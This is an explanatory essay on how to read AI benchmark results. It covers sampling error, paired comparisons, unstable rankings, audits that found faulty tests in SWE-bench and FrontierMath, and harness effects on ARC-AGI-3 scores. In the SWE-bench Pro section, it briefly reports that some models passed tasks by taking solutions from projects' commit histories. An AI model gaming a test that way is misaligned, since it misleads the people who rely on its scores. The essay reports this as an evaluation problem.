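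Dominance depends on how narrow the task groups are. A model that leads on both easy and hard tasks may still be worse at easy geometry, and a benchmark with more geometry could then reverse the order. If each task is its own group, A dominates B only if it solves every task that B solves. Few pairs of real models will meet that standard. A more practical check is to calculate the weight at which the order reverses, as with the 56% above, and ask whether any user would want a weight on the other side of it.

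### Luck, and what an error bar leaves out

Luck can also change the order when the mix of tasks stays the same. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and the rate the model would reach on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If the model succeeds on each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, then for *n* tasks

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

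GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions. For a model that scores 50% on it, the standard error is √(0.25/198), or about 3.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 43% to 57%.

The difference between two such models' scores has a larger error than either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. If each model were tested on a different set of 198 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, and a lead of less than 10 points could easily be luck.

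Two models usually take the same questions, which allows a sharper comparison. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 79 questions | 28 questions |
| A fails | 12 questions | 79 questions |

Model A scores 54% and model B scores 46% on the same 198 questions. On 158 of them, the models are both right or both wrong, so all the evidence about which is better comes from the other 40, of which A alone got 28 right and B alone got 12. A paired comparison uses these differences on individual questions. If *q* is the share of questions on which the models differ, *D* is the difference in their scores and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is √((*q* − *D*²)/*n*), which here is 3.1 points. A's lead of 8.1 points is 2.6 standard errors in the paired comparison, but only 1.6 if the two scores are treated as independent.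 The paired comparison requires results for each question, so readers can't make it from a leaderboard that publishes only totals.

Repeating a test reduces the luck that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and plots an interval of one standard error on each side of the mean, which is about half the width of a 95% interval. If a model has an even chance on every question, 16 runs reduce its standard error from 3.6 points to 0.9. But a model that always solves the same 99 questions and always fails the rest scores 50% on every run, so the repeats add no information about how it would do on 198 new questions.

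None of these intervals accounts for how the tasks in a grab-bag benchmark were chosen. The formulas assume that the tasks were drawn at random from a larger population, which is not how a grab-bag is assembled. The intervals therefore describe only a hypothetical population with the same mix of tasks. Suppose the benchmark in the first example had 6,000 easy and 4,000 hard tasks. X would still lead by 2 points, and the standard error of the difference, treating the two scores as independent, would fall to about 0.7 points. We could then be confident that X is better on that mix, but if the proportions were swapped, we would be confident that Y is better. However many tasks the benchmark has, the error bar does not account for a difference in difficulty between the benchmark and a user's own work.

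### Ranking the same models on other tasks

Researchers can measure how much the choice of tasks matters by averaging published results over different subsets of the tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) did this for four benchmarks. The models are now old, but the method still applies.

One of the four was SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models by their average score on every combination of tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four tasks out of eight, six different models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings. Most of these models were variations on the Transformer design, so small differences could decide which came first.

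Another of the four, Long Range Arena, tests how well models handle long inputs. The model with the best overall score came first on none of the five tasks that the paper lists, but won on the average by doing fairly well on several. Dehghani and colleagues also list four combinations that each leave out one task. The overall winner stayed first in two of these and lost first place in the other two. When the omitted task was ListOps, which involves nested operations on lists of numbers, a model from outside the overall top three came first.

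The way results are combined also affects rankings. On Atari games, researchers often divide an agent's score by a human's, and on a few games agents score orders of magnitude higher than humans. Those games dominate the mean, so many researchers now report the median. Dehghani and colleagues found that the algorithms ranked differently by mean than by median.

They also list rules that ignore the size of differences, such as ranking the models on each task and averaging the ranks. This stops a few extreme games from deciding the result, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and loses to B on a third. If they are the only models, A is ahead with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two more models, which finish behind both on the first two tasks and between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, which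 average 2, while B's remain 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67, so B is now ahead.

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks, five each in mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. They compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with the rankings from the other four benchmarks in its group.

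Both studies report Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means the rankings agree on 80% of pairs and disagree on 20%. The last column below applies this conversion.

| Study | Rankings compared | Models | Average tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghani and colleagues | One image task and the average of all 19 (VTAB) | 32 | 0.60 | 20% |
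| Dehghani and colleagues | One Atari game and the median of all 46 | 7 | 0.49 | 25.5% |
| Dehghani and colleagues | One control task and the average of all nine | 7 | 0.54 | 23% |
| Qian and colleagues | AIME 2024 and four other mathematics benchmarks | 11 | 0.52 | 24% |
| Qian and colleagues | ARC and four other reasoning benchmarks | 11 | 0.79 | 10.5% |

AIME is the lowest of the 15 benchmarks, and ARC and SuperGPQA, a knowledge benchmark, tie for the highest. The 11 models form 55 pairs, so on average AIME 2024 and another mathematics benchmark order about 13 pairs differently. Luck probably explains part of this, since AIME has only 30 problems.

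A buyer choosing between leading models can expect less agreement than these figures suggest. The models' average scores ranged from 28.5% to 69.1%, and almost any benchmark will rank a model at the top of that range above one at the bottom, but most practical choices are between models with much closer scores.

Qian and colleagues provide an example of this when they cut the benchmarks to 35% of their questions, using their own measures of quality to decide which to keep. The new ranking agreed closely with the old one, with a tau of 0.93. Qwen3-32B came first both times, and its lead in the original ranking was almost 5 points. The next three models had been within 1.2 points of one another, and all three changed places:

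| Model | All questions | Selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1% (1st) | 92.3% (1st) |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.3% (2nd) | 75.5% (4th) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.4% (3rd) | 81.9% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.1% (4th) | 77.7% (3rd) |

The selection may have favoured the larger models. One of the quality measures penalises questions that a larger model fails but a smaller model from the same family answers correctly. Removing such questions helps the largest member of each family, and Qwen3-8B was the only one of the four models that was not the largest in its family.

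That measure also shows how often a model with a lower overall score succeeds on a question that a higher-scoring model fails. Qian and colleagues compared models within each family, where the larger ones had higher overall scores. They report a score of e^(−12*r*), where *r* is the share of comparisons in which the larger model fails and the smaller one succeeds. Their published scores correspond to an *r* of roughly 1% on ARC and AIME 2024, 9% on MMLU-Pro and 12% on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations.

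The rate was above zero on all 15 benchmarks in the study, meaning that smaller models sometimes solved questions that larger ones missed. Qian and colleagues treat such cases as a sign of a problematic question, but the smaller model could also have guessed correctly on a multiple-choice test or have a skill that the larger one lacks. A low rate can also mean that a benchmark is hard for small models, because a model that solves nothing can't succeed where a larger one fails. Some models in the study solved none of AIME 2024.

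### What a higher average leaves open

Many papers claim more than a higher average. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper about the phrase "state of the art", reports that at major AI conferences the share of accepted papers using the phrase in their abstracts often exceeds 30%. Readers may take it to mean that a model is better by a meaningful amount, wins on most tasks, and would stay ahead if a few tasks changed. Oh turned these expectations into three checks. Each one looks at the leader's margin over a rival on each subject or dataset in a benchmark:

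- **Magnitude** is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. The leader fails if the result is 0.2 or less, which means that the average margin is at most a fifth of its typical variation.
- **Consistency** is the share of subjects on which the leader wins. The leader fails at 60% or less.
- **Stability** is the smallest share of subjects that someone would have to remove to take away the lead. The leader fails at 20% or less.

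Two hypothetical leaders on a benchmark with five subjects show how the checks differ from the average:

| | Margin on each subject, in points | Average margin | Magnitude | Subjects won | Removals that end the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First leader | +20, +1, −2, −3, −4 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Second leader | +1, +2, +1, +2, +1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5 of 5 | None |

The first leader has the larger average margin but fails the checks for consistency and stability. The second passes all three checks, and because it outscores its rival in every subject, reweighting the subjects cannot reverse their order.

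Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, using results available by the end of 2025. On most of them he took the top 20 models, which gives 190 pairs. A selection of the results, as percentages of pairs:

| Leaderboard | Subjects or datasets | Fail magnitude | Fail consistency | Fail stability | Fail at least one | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language models) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% | 75% |
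| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% | 49% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% | 64% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% | 9% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% | 36% |
| TSFM (forecasting, squared error) | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 65% |

Across all ten leaderboards, 891 of 1,702 pairs (52%) failed at least one check. Oh's headline finding of "more than half" is correct for the whole collection but overstates the problem for language models, where the failure rates were 39% and 44%. The collection also counts the same forecasting models and datasets twice, once with absolute errors, where 62% of pairs failed, and once with squared errors, where 75% failed. The rate was higher with squared errors because squaring lets one badly predicted dataset dominate the average.

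The share of subjects won by the model with the higher overall average shows more directly how often results on individual subjects differ from the overall ranking. On average, that model won 70% of subjects on HELM MMLU and 64% on LiveBench, and tied or lost on the rest.

The last column of the table comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard paired test that ranks the subject-by-subject margins by size and checks whether the wins outweigh the losses by more than luck would explain. Significance and Oh's checks measure different things. On HELM MMLU, 75% of pairs differed significantly and 39% failed a check, so at least 14% did both. For those pairs, the evidence of a difference is good, but the difference is small, uneven or dependent on a few subjects. On Open ASR, which has only eight datasets, 54% of pairs passed all three checks but only 9% differed significantly, so at least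 45% passed without strong evidence that the difference was more than luck.

Oh also varied the number of models and subjects on HELM MMLU. Failures were most common among the top ten models and became rarer as he extended the comparison to the top 60. This fits the reshuffling of close models in Qian and colleagues' results, and it weakens claims about first place. Reducing the number of subjects from 57 to as few as seven made little difference. This is expected because the three checks mainly measure how uneven a lead is, and adding subjects of the same kind does not make it more even. More subjects do reduce sampling error, so the finding is not a reason to prefer small benchmarks.

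The checks are easy to dispute as a definition of "better". A leader that wins 58% of subjects fails the consistency check, even though it wins more often than it loses. The stability check always removes the leader's best subjects, up to 11 of the 57 on HELM MMLU, so it is harsher than removing subjects at random. In the hypothetical example, a user who needs all five subjects equally may well choose the first leader, because its 20-point lead on one subject outweighs the few points it loses on others. Oh accepts that averages help people find good models and does not say that a model must pass the checks. He argues that an average alone supports the claim "ranks first on this benchmark" but not a claim of broad superiority. His example is someone who chooses a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score and gets a model that is weak at chemistry.

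The chemistry case raises the question of whether an average represents a model's performance on the different parts of a benchmark. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied this with 36 models and 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They sorted each benchmark's questions into between 2 and 20 groups, putting questions together when a model's answer probabilities on them were similar. They then calculated a number they call Harmony. For a group with a share *w*ᵢ of the questions and accuracy *a*ᵢ, and a model with overall accuracy *μ*,

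*p*ᵢ is proportional to *w*ᵢ × exp(−((*a*ᵢ − *μ*)/*b*)²)

Harmony = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *k*

where *k* is the number of groups, *b* sets how fast a group loses influence as its accuracy moves away from the average, and the *p*ᵢ add up to 1. Harmony is 1 when all groups have equal influence and falls towards 0 when one group has nearly all of it.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), but often changed by a statistically significant amount on those with low Harmony, such as PubMedQA (questions about medical research). Some of this difference may arise because they removed more questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks. They also measured changes in scores, which don't affect the ranking if every model's score changes equally. The results show that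 some averages depend heavily on near-duplicate questions. This is a reason to check rankings, but the experiment doesn't show how many are wrong.

A model can have high Harmony even if its accuracy differs widely between groups, because *b* grows with the spread of the model's own results. Model X from the first example scores 90% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, in a 60:40 mix, and its Harmony is 0.90. Model Y, with 70% and 35%, also gets 0.90, and so would a model with 72% and 68%. A reader needs the accuracies for each group to see whether the order of X and Y could reverse.

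### One index, several versions

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed twice in early September 2026, when several leading models were already on it. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gives the leading models' scores as of 2 September, under version 4.1.1. Version 4.2 followed on 4 September, dropping GPQA Diamond, which had become saturated, and adding AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Within days, version 4.3 replaced the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and replaced a test of banking tasks with AutomationBench-AA.

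| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | 48 | −14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

All five models lost 12 to 14 points because the tests had changed, but none overtook another. A tie between Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 did become a 2-point lead for Fable 5.

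The order at the top was less stable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, Fable 5.1 was first and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was second, 4 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, Astra was level with Fable 5.1 at 53 and 6 points ahead of Sol. The two replaced tests carried only 15% of the total weight. Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has only 66 tasks. That difference accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's 6-point lead over Sol.

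The two leaders are ahead on different tests. According to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 scores higher on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a scientific programming test, while Astra scores higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. Shifting weight from SciCode to Terminal-Bench would favour Astra, and the reverse would favour Fable 5.1.

Astra does not dominate its predecessor either. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a drop of about 45 rating points from Sol to Astra on GDPval-AA v2, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. A separate index for coding agents contains a similar exception:

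| Coding test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 56% | 37% | +19 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 62% | 54% | +8 |
| DeepSWE | 68% | 72% | −4 |

If the other two tests share the remaining weight equally, Sol would lead overall only if DeepSWE had more than 77% of the total. Few people would choose such weights unless their own work looked like DeepSWE. Astra therefore stays ahead of Sol under most reweightings, even though it does not lead on every test, but a small change in the weights can decide whether Astra or Fable 5.1 ranks higher.

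Scores from different versions of the index should not be ranked together. Muse Spark 1.3 (max) had 62 points at its release and 48 on version 4.3, and its page on Artificial Analysis later showed 37. Ranking models by comparing that 37 with another model's older score would be meaningless. Raschka avoids this in his guide by keeping a separate entry for each version.

### The gap that justifies "A is better than B"

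Two scores are enough to support the claim that A scored higher than B on version 4.3, but the claim that A would complete more tasks of this kind than B should rest on a lead of at least about two standard errors. The table shows this minimum lead in percentage points for two models that score near 50%. The paired column assumes that the models disagree on a fifth of the tasks.

| Tasks | Lead needed, paired results | Lead needed, totals only |
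|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 20 |
| 200 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3,000 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

These thresholds apply to two models chosen before anyone saw the results. A leaderboard of 20 models has 190 pairs, and if all 20 were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would cross a 5% significance threshold by chance. A reader who picks out the largest gap therefore needs a wider margin, or the same result on new tasks.

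A significant lead on one benchmark is not enough to support a broad claim such as "A is better at coding than B". A should also lead on every major group of tasks, or the order should reverse only if the groups are weighted in a way that hardly any user would choose. The lead should also appear on other benchmarks whose makers chose their tasks independently.

By these standards, there is a reasonable case that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at command-line work. Its 19.2-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is more than twice the standard error of about 8.5 points, estimated from the totals alone. The DeepSWE results weaken the case that it is better at coding in general. Astra's 7.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be luck. In Oh's data, the leads for first place were much smaller, at 1.04 points on LiveBench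 and 0.07 points on HELM MMLU.

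## What audits of the tasks show about milestones

A milestone claim is about particular tasks, so it requires those tasks to be sound, but they don't have to be equal units or a representative mix of subjects. If a benchmark's tests reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, the list of tasks a model has completed may omit tasks it can do or include tasks it can't.

### Six things to state

Here is a fairly complete milestone claim from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 on a list of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A program checked the proof. Astra found it in its only official attempt, within a limit of $300 and 72 hours, using a published harness with no internet access. Nobody was known to have solved the problem before. The claim states:

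- the task, including the version of the benchmark it comes from
- the success bar, which here is a machine-checked proof
- the number of attempts, and how many succeeded
- the budget in money, time or tokens
- the harness, and any human help
- whether the model could have seen the answer in training

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) takes up a complaint from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce their AI successes in mathematics but not their failures. Without the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate. The announcements often also leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance.

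The standard for success can be vague even when experts do the grading. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a test of AI-written proofs in which graders accepted proofs with minor flaws that would probably be easy to fix. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

The number of attempts matters because "can solve" may mean "solved once". Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers on a single run, but 46% at least once in 32 runs. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32. A model can also get the same score on two runs by solving different problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the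 48 problems in each of two runs but eight in total, so it solved only four both times.

Support for a claim that a model cannot do something also depends on the number of attempts. Epoch AI took ten problems that GPT-5 had missed in all 32 runs and ran the model another 100 times on each, without success. After 132 failures on a problem, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 2%. After only three failures, it could still be as high as 63%.

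### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI coding. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before a human fixed it, and must fix the fault. It cannot see the tests that decide whether it succeeded. Some of these tests check the fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

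By February 2026 progress on the benchmark seemed to have slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

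- In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra functions. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
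- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. The 362 unaudited tasks are unlikely to have tests that reject every correct solution, since o3 passed them consistently, but some may have tests that accept incorrect solutions, which an audit of failures would not find.

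### A ceiling that looks like a plateau

Let *φ* be the share of faulty tasks in a benchmark, *q* a model's success rate on the sound tasks, and *g* its success rate on the faulty ones. Its score is then

*S* = (1 − *φ*)*q* + *φg*

If nobody can pass the faulty tasks, *g* is 0 and the highest possible score is 1 − *φ*, or 83.6% for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then have narrowed their gap to that ceiling from 8.7 points to 2.7. A large improvement could therefore have looked like a slowdown, because the failure rate fell by only about a quarter across all 500 tasks but would have fallen by more than two thirds, from 10.4% to 3.2%, on the 418 tasks without a known fault.

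However, models did pass some of the faulty tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. The table shows how much passing faulty tasks could matter, assuming that the earlier model passed none of the 82.

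| | Score on all 500 tasks | Success on the 418 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier best model | 74.9% | 89.6% |
| Later best model, if it passed no faulty tasks | 80.9% | 96.8% |
| Later best model, if it passed 31 faulty tasks | 80.9% | 89.4% |

The same six-point rise could thus reflect a large gain in coding ability or none. Readers would need the results for each task to tell which.

OpenAI also tested whether models had seen the benchmark in training. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's identification number.

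OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it in training. The evidence for exposure is strong, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected, so the share of the gains that came from memorization is unknown. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest because its own models compete on the benchmark. But its examples are public, so anyone can check them by comparing a task's description with its tests.

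### Tests that accept incorrect code

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after a second audit.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how this audit worked. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

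A model can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because models can pass some broken tasks. If they could not, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count of broken tasks and 65.9% by the engineers'. The best score was already above both, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agents called broken and at least 105 of those that the engineers called broken.

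Some of these passes probably came from tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Models can also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

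A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had warned about lenient tests the day after OpenAI's original recommendation. Its author used Claude to audit 100 tasks chosen at random, so the sample included tasks that models usually pass. One task was to let users register without an email address, but every test supplied one, so a model could pass without making the change. In another task, a correct solution would fail because the tests came from a version of the software in which "is not one of" wrongly worked the same way as "is one of". This was one person's audit, and it relied heavily on a model's judgment, but OpenAI's larger audit later found the same kinds of fault.

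Overly strict tests miss milestones that models have reached, and overly lenient ones record milestones that models haven't reached. These errors can partly cancel out in a total score, but not in a list of completed tasks. Before claiming that a model can do a particular task, someone should read the tests and the model's solution, even if the claim isn't about whether the project's maintainers would accept the code.

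### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems were unpublished and had passed expert review, but many were faulty too. When Epoch AI released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, and Epoch AI said it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, the corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI was auditing its own benchmark, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number.

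| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

These errors undermine an earlier estimate of what models could not do. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its runs of many models on Tiers 1 to 3 and found that 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved in at least one run. Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems than the last. Extrapolating from this, Epoch AI guessed that the total would not exceed 70% however many runs it added. It allowed 10 percentage points for faulty problems and concluded that the models of the time probably could not solve about 20% of the benchmark.

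If a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors alone could account for the entire 30% that Epoch AI expected to remain unsolved, and perhaps no sound problem was beyond the models' ability. This is not certain, because models may have solved some of the faulty problems, and not every error makes a problem unsolvable. But the 20% estimate of the models' limits depended heavily on a guess about the quality of the test.

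According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that reposts Epoch AI's announcements, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. This makes sense if the errors held back all the models about equally. The errors matter more for the claim that a model has passed 50% than for the claim that one model is better than another, because fixing them can raise a score past 50% without any change to the model.

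### Names and contents

Even a sound task may test something narrower than its benchmark's name suggests. The "SWE" in SWE-bench Verified stands for software engineering, but its tasks are all bugs that people had already reported and fixed in a dozen Python projects. None of them requires a model to decide what to build or to write a program from scratch. A pass shows that the model can make one kind of change to existing code.

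A high score on GPQA Diamond, which people often describe as "PhD-level science", supports a milestone about answering hard science questions. Planning experiments would need its own test. On an Epoch AI podcast, the host pointed out that a model may do well on the benchmark's questions and still be unable to do all the work of a scientist with a PhD. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, replied that the strong models do generalise to other questions of the same kind.

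It is uncertain which skill a correct answer on FrontierMath demonstrates. The benchmark's makers wanted to test creative problem-solving as well as knowledge and long calculations. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explains that it may not test creativity well, because a technique that a problem's author considers original may already be in the mathematical literature. A model that knows the literature can then solve the problem without inventing the technique. Its answer is still correct, but it is weaker evidence of creativity than the author intended.

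### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The score depends on both the share of games completed and how many actions the model needs compared with humans.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results on the semi-private games with two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

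| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations to fit its context window. Astra scored higher with the Adapter's lowest setting than with the Standard harness's highest. The "max" run cost about $17,300 with the Adapter, compared with $26,100 with the Standard harness.

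OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time, and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise long histories. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted a better score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

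The right harness depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and believes that a future general intelligence should succeed under them. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize now publishes both results. The Adapter result is more useful for deciding whether to use Astra, and the Standard result for comparing it with another company's model.

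Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely shared claim that Astra had scored 99.9% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Adapter, a caveat The Next Web had itself omitted when it published the claim. With the Standard harness for both, the gap is 55 points instead of 92. This is still a very large gain, but the other 37 points came from the change of harness and settings.

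Claims about human-level performance also need care. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve every game, while OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. Both can be true, since different people may solve different games and the score penalises extra actions. With the Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median number of actions for people who completed the level, among about 500 members of the public. This is a real milestone for efficiency in closed puzzle games with fixed rules, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

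### Sixty-eight open problems

Each task in FrontierMath Erdős is meant to be worth solving for its own sake. The 68 tasks are mathematical conjectures that were all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 unsolved problems on the site. He looked for problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. His choice was subjective, as he and Adamczewski admit, but a solution can matter to mathematicians regardless of which other problems he chose.

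A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. This almost eliminates faulty grading, provided the Lean statement matches the original conjecture. Requiring Lean also makes the tasks harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model that fails a task may have found the right idea but run out of money while writing it in Lean.

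In the official run, each of five models had one attempt per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness. The totals below include the official run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
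| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, for less than $300. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, so none would have counted in the official run. Whether Astra "can solve" two problems or five depends on the budget and the number of attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra made two to five attempts at most of the other 63 problems, which is too few to show that it could not solve them.

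Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release that month of over 700 proofs. They are milestones for mathematics, but the total is not a score for any model, because it counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Comparing OpenAI's unofficial solutions with Astra's official two would require knowing how many problems OpenAI's system tried, at what cost and with how much human help.

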